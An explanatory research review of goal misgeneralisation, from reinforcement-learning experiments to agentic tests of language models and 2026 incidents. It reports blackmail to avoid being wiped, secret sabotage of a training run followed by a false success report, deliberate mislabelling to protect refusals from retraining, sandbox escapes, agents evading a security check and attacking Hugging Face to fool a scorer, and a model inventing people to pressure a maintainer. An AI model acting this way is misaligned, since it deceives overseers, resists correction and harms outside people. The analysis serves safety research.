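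Pan and colleagues also varied how finely an agent could control a car. They rounded each acceleration the agent chose to the nearest multiple of a number ε. A choice of 0.4 becomes 0 if ε is 1, but stays 0.4 if ε is 0.1. As ε became smaller, agents could carry out more distinct policies, and their true reward fell while their proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

The finer control barely raised agents' scores even on the proxy they trained on. In the usual account of Goodhart's curse, by contrast, the proxy score rises as the true value falls. Many policies may score about equally on a proxy, and a wider choice can include some that are much worse in ways the proxy does not measure.

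Pan and colleagues trained a new agent at each level of control, so each one learned with the options it would later have. Their experiment therefore does not test whether a trained agent keeps a fixed goal when it gains options. The reward was also wrong from the start, so the result is a case of reward misspecification. To test whether a learned goal stays fixed, they would have had to train an agent on a correct reward with coarse control, freeze it, and then give it fine control.

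The results support part of the argument that more options can bring more problems, because the proxy stayed the same while the set of possible policies grew. They also show that a proxy can look good in advance. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, even where optimising the proxy lowered the true reward.

### Near misses for a direct test

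A direct test would block an action during training, freeze the agent, and then make the action available. *Action masking*, which sets the probability of forbidden moves to practically zero, often creates similar conditions for game-playing agents.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents with a mask and tested them without it. The agents gathered resources in a simple strategy game, and the mask kept them from sending commands to squares where they had no unit. With the mask, agents earned an average of 40 points on every map size. Without it, they earned 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next and about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, the agents without the mask sent about 150 commands per game to squares where they had no unit.

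The sequence of steps is right, but the restored actions served no goal. The agents' use of them therefore shows that they had lost some of their skill, but not what goal they were pursuing.

Huang and Ontañón also explain why a mask produces such errors. Suppose a network gives four actions equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. Masking one raises the others to 33% each, and the training update to the masked action's score is zero. Once we remove the mask, that score depends on the network's starting weights and on what its shared layers learned from other actions. If we masked "cover the sensor" for the cleaning robot and then restored that action, the robot might use the tape for reasons unrelated to its goal.

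Leaving the action on the list but making it fail causes the opposite problem. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), training reduces the probability of an action wherever it fails. Because the network shares parameters between situations, the action also becomes less likely in situations where it would work, before the agent has reached them. The effect is strongest for actions that rarely work, such as going down a staircase. A robot with the sensor goal might then ignore the tape because it had learned that the command does nothing, and a tester would wrongly conclude that its goal was safe.

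Agents that take a description of each action as input avoid some of these difficulties. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* tested such agents on sets of actions they had never used in training. But it scored them only on the reward they had trained for, in tasks that did not separate that reward from a proxy. A low score could mean that an agent misunderstood the new actions or that it used them competently to pursue a different goal.

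*Strategy Masking* (2025) trained an agent purely to win a game in which players can lie, recorded its choices over 5,000 games, and calculated what the same frozen network would have chosen if lying had carried a penalty. The agent's tendency to lie changed substantially. The study's mask covers parts of the reward, so it changes what the agent values but not which actions are available. A test of option expansion must add actions while keeping what the agent values fixed.

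No published experiment appears to meet all the requirements of a direct test.

| Experiment | Correct feedback in training | Agent frozen for the test | New option |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved | Yes | Yes | None |
| CoinRun, permeable wall | Yes | Yes | Going further right, but the agent already missed coins |
| Keys and chests | Yes | Yes | Collecting surplus keys, with fewer chests as well |
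| Monster game | Yes | Yes | More time, with the same actions |
| Tree game | Yes | No | More skill |
| Traffic, finer control | No | No | More precise actions |
| Strategy game, mask removed | Yes | Yes | Restored actions that served no goal |

### Designing a direct test

Researchers could train the cleaning robot as before, with only vacuuming and waiting available, then stop its learning and offer it four new actions, one at a time. Each new action takes an effort of 1, and vacuuming is still worth 7 under both goals.

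| New action | Value if the goal is a clean floor | Value if the goal is a zero reading |
|---|---|---|
| Put tape over the sensor | −1 | 9 |
| Put tape on the wall | −1 | −1 |
| Use a dry mop, which cleans the floor | 9 | 9 |
| Use a wet mop, which cleans the floor but leaves water that the sensor registers as dust | 9 | −1 |

A robot that pursues clean floors should use both mops and neither kind of tape. One that pursues a zero reading should tape over the sensor and use the dry mop, but not use the other mop or the other tape. A robot that favours anything new, or doesn't understand its tools, should show neither pattern. Taping over the sensor would by itself be weak evidence of the robot's goal, just as collecting a coin is.

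The robot needs to know what the tools do without having learned whether anyone approves of their use. Experimenters could give it recordings of each tool's effects on the floor and the sensor, without rewards, and check that it predicts those effects correctly before they offer it any choice. They should also decide in advance what reward the inspector would give each action. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the robot had learned the wrong goal or only lacked feedback.

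Two comparison groups would help to identify the cause. In one, the robots would have all four tools throughout training, with correct rewards. If they also taped over the sensor, the cause would be the training method or the reward rather than the missing options. Training with all four tools may also prevent the problem, but here it is meant to show that the robots can learn the intended goal.

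The other group would train with only vacuuming and waiting, but its sensor would sometimes stick at zero or at a high reading. These robots could then learn from feedback that the floor matters rather than the reading. If they ignored the tape while robots from the main group used it, the difference would probably come from their goals, because the tape would be equally new to both groups.

The room, the dust and the length of each round should stay the same when the robot gains the tools, so that no other change can explain the result. Removing the tools afterwards would show whether the robot still vacuums competently.

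The experiment would also need many separately trained robots, because agents can learn different goals from the same training. If 20 robots all left the sensor alone, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 robots with no failures. Each CoinRun agent took roughly 30 hours to train on one graphics processor, so 300 of them would take about 9,000 hours. Training in a small grid world should take far less time, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have already trained more than three times as many agents in a simplified maze.

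## Experiments with language models that are given tools

A language model in a chat can only write text for someone to read. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to *tools*, which are programs that the model runs by writing commands in a fixed format, for example to send an email, edit a file or transfer money. In this *agentic setting*, the model gains new options and can use them without further training, so the move from chat to tools is the closest modern case of option expansion.

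The comparison with the cleaning robot's arm is imperfect. Many models practise with tools when they learn to write code or search the web, so the tools may be familiar. But their training may lack feedback on harmful ways to use them. A closer comparison is a robot that used its arm for mopping throughout training, but never with tape in reach.

### Claude 4's safety training

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which models from several developers did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model is given the goal of serving American interests and access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model, with his superiors' approval, and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. This is a *honeypot evaluation*, a test that offers a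 tempting harmful action and records whether the model takes it.

The Claude 4 models were among those that failed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. Nearly all the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless had consisted of conversations with a user, without tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, or the model might have picked it up from other training, such as training for skills. The third was that safety training had left a gap, where the model went back to patterns from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They think the third explanation is largely right, and that Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as it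 would expect an AI in such a story to act.

The first explanation would be reward misspecification. The third differs from typical goal misgeneralisation, because a model that reverts to behaviour it learned in pretraining may have learned nothing definite from its safety training about such situations.

### Training that reduced the failures

Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of extra examples. They measured each version's average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypot evaluations, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The original model misbehaved 22% of the time. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

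| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first training set contained about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and the model behaved correctly in all of them. Training on this set still removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. To make the second set, the researchers instructed the model to consider ethics and openness while it wrote its responses, then deleted those instructions before training. The model's choices were as correct as before, but it now discussed why blackmail or sabotage would be wrong instead of only doing its task.

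The advice set is the most informative. It contains no tools, and the user faces the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The AI only has to give good advice. Yet this set reduced misbehaviour as much as one 28 times its size that imitated the tests. The paper's introduction gives the resulting rate of misbehaviour as zero, though the detailed results imply about 1%. Most of the effect depended on the last step in preparing the set, when Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

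Training on other chats without tools largely prevented Claude 4's failures, so the absence of tools from its safety training can't be their only cause. The earlier safety chats seem to have lacked the right content as well as the right format.

Training on imitations of a test also has a drawback. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such examples, and its blackmail rate fell to almost zero. But in situations far from those examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Similarly, the patched robot learned to leave tape alone but still pursued a zero reading.

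In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model that had only been pretrained on a mix of documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it a short round of ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This result covers only blackmail and has a different starting point, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation.

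### The test with unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether safety training works better when it looks more like an agentic setting. They started with simple chats in which a user makes a harmful request. They kept the request unchanged but added descriptions of tools that were of no use for it. They also made the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model, longer and more varied. Some of the new system prompts described a scenario in which helping the user would be acceptable.

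According to the paper's introduction, training on these altered chats "substantially reduced" misbehaviour in agentic settings. The results section describes a "small but significant" improvement in how quickly scores on the honeypot evaluations rose during training. The second description is closer to the measurement, since a faster rise in scores doesn't show that the model ended up much safer.

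The models also received the tools and the new system prompts at the same time, so either could explain the results. To separate their effects, researchers could give one group of models only the tool descriptions and another group irrelevant text of the same length.

A list of tools changes the model's prompt even if the model never calls one. If the tool descriptions did contribute to the failures, then failures in agentic settings may come partly from an unfamiliar prompt, which is an ordinary distributional shift, and only partly from the new options the tools provide.

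### Whether refusals carry over to tool calls

Honeypot evaluations differ from ordinary chats in many ways besides giving the model tools. Several teams have tried to compare the two settings more directly by checking whether a model that refuses a request in words also refuses to carry it out with tools.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, came closest to changing only the tools. They asked two models to make bank transfers under a rule that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum. The requests and rules were the same with and without a transfer tool. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rule. With it, the model made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of cases where the request was worded plainly, and in 85% of cases where the request called the transfer something else,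 such as an internal correction. In one example, the model refused to send $2,000 when it could only chat, but sent $1,000 twice when it had the tool.

Three problems complicate the comparison. A model that has no way to move money can decline just because it lacks the means, although in the example it did cite the limit. The other model, Mistral 7B, also broke the rule in text in up to 18% of cases of some types, although the paper's summary reports perfect compliance for both models. And a model that attempts a forbidden transfer after a plain request may be bad at applying rules while it uses tools, which would be capability misgeneralisation.

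Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models harmful requests in chat and matching requests with tools available, in areas such as finance and healthcare. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. A model's refusal rate in chat did not predict this failure rate well. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and had the highest failure rate, while Command R 7B refused 67% and had the lowest. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low failure rate did not come from choosing calls more carefully.

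The wording of the requests changed along with the tools, since the chat versions never mentioned tools and the other versions named the ones to use. Rewording alone might have led the model to comply with some of the requests it refused in chat, but the study has no comparison group that would show how many.

Gupta and colleagues also identified, in each model, a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is related to refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were present, and in all five, unsafe calls were more likely when it was weak. Restoring the pattern to its strength in the matching chat stopped between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It stopped 90% in the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, but that model had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Most of the improvement came from the models making no call at all,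 and the calls they still made were mostly unsafe. What the models learned from chat training thus seems to carry over to decisions about tools in a weaker form, but this weakening explains only part of the failure.

A model can refuse a request in text and still make a forbidden tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models with requests for confidential data and similar material. When the system prompt stressed safety, the models did this in 219 of about 4,500 runs, or 5%. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

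Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira judged whether the model had refused by its last message, which came after all its tool calls. In most of their scenarios, they counted any use of a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden. A model that opened a record, recognised the problem and then declined to go on would therefore count as both refusing and taking a forbidden action.

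The paper also notes that much of the difference between models reflects how often each one uses tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. However, a model may make no calls because it declined the request, so excluding runs without calls may hide some of Claude's real advantage.

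Training on text alone can change how some models use tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained seven small open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the examples involved a tool. They then gave the models new harmful requests and a tool that fetched a web page. In three of the seven models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests.

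The results for the other four models were unclear. Two stopped using the tool for harmless requests as well, another produced garbled tool calls, and the last made about a fifth fewer harmless calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. They also found that, before this training, 34% of harmful calls came with a written refusal. Fetching a page does no damage by itself, so the study provides little evidence about payments or messages. But along with the advice set for Claude, it is good evidence that what models learn from text can carry over to their tool use, though not reliably.

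### A wrong goal or a gap in training

The two explanations of Claude 4's failures lead to different predictions. If chat training taught the model a wrong goal, such as giving answers that sound harmless, it should pursue that goal consistently in agentic settings, and more chat training that rewards the same answers should not help. If safety training instead left a gap, the model's behaviour in that gap should depend on its earlier training and on incidental details of the situation, so altering only the earlier training should change the behaviour.

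Several results fit the second set of predictions better. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a random name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was high in both cases. Kutasov and colleagues infer that their safety training had partly tied good behaviour to the character of Claude. The stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour even though the later chat training was the same as in the comparison group. The weakened refusal pattern that Gupta and colleagues found also looks more like training that only partly generalised than like the pursuit of a different goal.

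Another argument in *Teaching Claude Why* is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues observed that behaviour kept improving during further reinforcement learning, and took this as evidence that neither faulty rewards nor other training had caused the problem. But they used a smaller type of model and trained it only on tasks that target harmlessness, so the experiment can't show whether training for skills had done damage in Claude 4. The success of a remedy doesn't establish the cause either, since good examples could suppress blackmail wherever the tendency came from.

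Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment* (November 2025) suggests that a gap in safety training can also preserve habits learned after pretraining. The problem began as reward misspecification, because a model could earn reward by cheating on programming tasks during training. It learned to do so, and then misbehaved in other ways too. Safety training with ordinary chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it went on misbehaving in agentic tasks, so anyone who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

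### How earlier training selects a goal

Earlier training can determine which goal a model learns later, so the distinction between a wrong goal and a gap may be less sharp than it seems. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same pretrained model on different documents about its supposed values. One set of documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

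The identical chats were compatible with both values, just as the robot's training was with two goals. Li and colleagues deliberately supplied the influence that decided between the values, which made its effect visible. In ordinary training, that influence comes from the text the model was already trained on. The same influence might therefore explain both a model that "reverts to pretraining" and one that "learns the wrong goal".

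Li and colleagues then applied the method to two versions of the open model Qwen, training them on documents that explained how an AI should think about its own replacement, followed by chats with a single question and answer. In the test, the model handled a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one version and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on the documents or the chats alone did not reduce misbehaviour nearly as much.

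The documents were about self-preservation, which was also the subject of the test, so the model did not have to generalise as far as from cheese to politics. The advantage of using the documents also shrank with more data. In one of the two Qwen versions, training on enough chats with written-out reasoning worked about as well without the documents as with them. Enough good chats may eventually make the documents unnecessary.

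The contents of the documents also affected the models' behaviour. Some models that had read only a list of rules misused those rules to justify harmful actions. One Qwen version did this in 20% of cases. The rate was 12% when the documents added more detailed rules and 2% when they added the reasons for each rule.

### A contrary result from OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an experiment that mostly failed to find that documents about badly behaved AIs make a model behave worse in agentic settings. Such an effect would be expected if behaviour in those settings depends on patterns from pretraining. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini: one trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose well, one on 230,000 in which they choose badly, and one on neither. They then trained all three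 to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. On agentic tests, where the models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. In some chat tests, the version given documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the version given no extra documents, perhaps because any exposure to the subject made the model pay more attention to it.

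This is evidence against the simple claim that a model's stories about AI determine how it acts as an agent. The documents came to about 340 million tokens, compared with 41 million in Li and colleagues' work, so a shortage of text does not obviously explain the result. Two other differences might explain the conflicting results. OpenAI's documents described AIs making choices, whereas Anthropic's also described the values that the developer wanted the model to have. OpenAI also deliberately left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, and Li and colleagues found that documents did little until chats showed the model how to act on them.

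The exception in OpenAI's results is a blackmail scenario adapted from Anthropic's, in which the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs did better than the one trained on text about badly behaved ones. The two companies' findings therefore agree on the test they share. Blackmail by a threatened AI may be such a familiar plot that stories have an unusually strong effect on whether a model does it. If so, the success of stories in reducing blackmail is a poor guide to their effect on more ordinary misconduct, such as cheating on a programming task.

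### Simulated deployments in 2026

Later models have done much better on the original blackmail test, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's set of agentic honeypots. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore searched for new failures. They used an AI auditor to play the people and simulate the tools in long fictional deployments, and ran each scenario 20 times per model.

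In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent on a project to remove certain internal patterns from another model. It has objected on the other model's behalf, and the project leader has overruled it and restricted its posting in a discussion channel, but it can still edit files. In the main example, it planted a file of zeros that the training program loaded instead of the approved data, so the run appeared to succeed while changing nothing. It then reported success and admitted the change only when asked directly. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. Only one of the other eleven models interfered secretly, and it did so once, though many of them blocked or altered the work and told the team.

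In a chat, the same model could only have objected. The scenario shows how file access lets a model that objects commit sabotage, but Lynch and colleagues did not run a version without file access, so they did not measure how much the access contributed.

Another case fit the pattern of the nearest unblocked strategy. Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant at a fictional Anthropic, found evidence that the company had published a misleading safety result. It raised the matter with its superiors, who told it to stop. It then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message, and a channel shared with other companies didn't let AI assistants post. So it gave its evidence to a hesitant colleague and helped her write a post for that channel. The auditor running the scenario had instructions never to suggest going outside the company. The case is hard to classify because the assistant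 also warned her of the risks and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. When Lynch and colleagues ran a revised scenario on many models, direct leaks were rare, occurring in at most 3 in 20 runs.

The clearest evidence of a consistent goal comes from a simpler experiment, in which models had to label records of another AI's behaviour. In every record, the AI had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". One version of the prompt said that developers would use records with this label to train such refusals out of future models. With this prompt, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74%. When the prompt said instead that developers would penalise records with the label "compliant", the error rates fell to 17% and 3%.

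The records and the correct answers were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the stated consequences. A goal of preserving refusals explains why the errors followed those consequences, which a gap in training would not explain by itself. Anthropic plausibly wants Claude to refuse to help with mass surveillance in a chat, and the same value may lead Claude to give wrong labels once it can influence another model's training. That would closely fit the pattern of goal misgeneralisation, although nobody has traced the value to a particular stage of training.

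The effect also appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 ran a whole audit of another model and then labelled the result. It gave the wrong label in all 10 runs with the first kind of consequence and in none with the second. In the simpler experiment, an explicit option to decline reduced the errors, but some Claude models still gave wrong labels in up to 27% of cases. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen records that touched on values Claude tends to defend, so the comparison does not show that other models are generally more reliable.

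A single stable goal does not readily explain an agent's behaviour in every scenario. In one, a company founder asks an agent to help conceal a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In one other run it refused to send a misleading notice, and in another it warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

### The limits of honeypot evaluations

A low score on a honeypot evaluation may mean that the model has recognised the test. Lynch and colleagues report that, in an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal patterns by which it represents that it is in a test. The same model had trained on imitations of such tests, so it had unusually good opportunities to learn what they look like. Suppressing internal activity could have side effects, but the result shows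 that a score of zero does not necessarily mean the tendency is gone.

A test score can understate how often a model does harm if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and always behaves well in those, but does harm in 20% of the situations it takes to be real. It then does harm in 2% of tests, a tenth of the rate at which it would do harm in similar real situations.

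Recognising that a scenario is artificial can also make a model behave worse. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a story, some of its misbehaviour was a response to an artificial plot, and the same model might behave better in a real office. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

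Interventions that seem to improve behaviour face the same difficulty. Documents about AI safety might teach a model to recognise safety tests, and OpenAI's researchers say their experiment did not control for this. The Claude models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned about it in pretraining, but they might still have learned what safety tests are generally like.

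Lynch and colleagues also adjusted their scenarios until some model failed, so the failure rates are not suitable estimates for ordinary use. This adjustment can make other models look safer than they are, because a scenario tuned to one model's weaknesses may miss another's. Twenty runs without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate that would be far too high for an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day.

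## Incidents with AI agents in real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported cases in which agents used options that nobody had planned to give them, with effects on real people and companies. In a honeypot evaluation, by contrast, researchers write the temptation into the scenario. The four cases below all began in evaluations rather than ordinary use, and in three of them the testers had switched off safeguards that developers use in public products.

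### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. One of its tasks was a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the competition's rules called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model worked in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that should have blocked access to GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and submitted its result publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it.

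Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission. OpenAI says this was because they were less persistent and found no weakness. If so, some of them may also have treated the submission as part of the task, in which case the new model differed from them only in being able to complete it. But a model may also stop at a barrier because it treats the barrier as a limit it should not bypass. To test which explanation is right, OpenAI could give an earlier model an open route to GitHub and see whether it posts there.

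The conflicting instructions explain why the model might try to post on GitHub, but not why it bypassed a barrier to do so. They also can't explain another case, in which the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its actions and told the user it was doing so to get around the check.

OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that part of the problem is a failure of capability. However, OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and forgetfulness is a poor explanation when a model describes the check it is evading.

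### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, from a target program. Under the instructions, an agent that used another method would fail. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they shared a service for installing software. Some discovered they could use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

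In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on an investigation they carried out at OpenAI's offices. Two of them are from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents that posted over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

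Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the target. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got each flag. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems analyse 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and these systems found that 97 of the agents were interested in the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents got the flags, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

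The transcripts include the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts Fortune (2026), which suggested soon after the incident that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. Agents occasionally rejected a step on ethical grounds. For example, one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

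The agents knew what the task allowed, and many recognised that Hugging Face was a real company outside it, so neither unclear instructions nor a belief that the target was simulated explains their behaviour well.

### What OpenAI found in its training records

OpenAI searched its records for the origin of the behaviour and found that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a mock social media site that had no way of setting the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned a reward. Another agent had to recreate a hidden program, and earned a reward by copying the original. In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often over time.

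The research model had also trained during a period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. The intrusion is a poor example of option expansion alone, because some of the options agents used in July resembled ones available in training, and the feedback on similar behaviour had been wrong.

Rewards can strengthen only what an agent already does, so they don't fully explain why the behaviour began. In the earliest case OpenAI describes, from 8 May, an agent needed online files for a spreadsheet task and tried to get internet access when it couldn't open them. Rewards for milder cheating may have encouraged this, or the agent may simply have been persistent. OpenAI believes the improvised messaging first arose when agents generalised from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents was useful. That first step resembles goal misgeneralisation,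 because appropriate feedback in one setting produced unwanted behaviour in another. OpenAI says training then reinforced the messaging.

The rise in probing doesn't by itself prove that rewards caused it. Agents become more capable during training, and may probe more because they notice more openings. It would be more informative to compare tasks in which probing had earned a reward with similar tasks in which it had not.

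OpenAI reports that tasks that no model has ever solved made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the evaluation, although they are only 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898 tasks). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. The comparison between tasks combines the effects of difficulty and time, because an agent can stop once it solves its task, while one with an impossible task may keep searching until its budget runs out.

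After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models compromised outside systems when they ran with the standing instructions and software of its public coding product. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of the rate under the simpler research instructions. This is good evidence that the setting affects the behaviour. It doesn't show that the agents had misunderstood their limits, since many had stated those limits correctly and ignored them. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so either could have caused the fall.

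### Real targets in a supposed simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to find a flag on a fictional network. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left it connected.

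The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs, it recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The third, an internal research model, broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

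Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. A mistaken belief explains the research model's attack well, since the attack ended when the model corrected that belief. The explanation is weaker for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

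Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It needed an account to publish its software, and registering required a phone number, so it tried several ways of getting money for one. Anthropic considers going to these lengths less than ideal, whatever the model believed. The belief that its target was simulated may also have come partly from training. If a model is rewarded for completing tasks in realistic simulations, training can reinforce the conclusion that a realistic target is simulated, because that conclusion lets the model continue with the task.

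noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes a document that Anthropic produced after its July account. The document covers four incidents, with seven runs and four models.

### Internet access given on purpose

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. In July 2026, it tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

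AISI concludes that the agents took these actions to complete a difficult task. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because it thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to the agent within the permitted limits. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

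Mythos 5 acted against real targets in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests, although only Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access. This kind of behaviour can therefore occur without that false statement. Mythos 5 may still have believed that the people it deceived were fictional. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed.

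### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations can all be partly true, and none fits every case equally well.

| Explanation | Best fit | Main difficulty | Training evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
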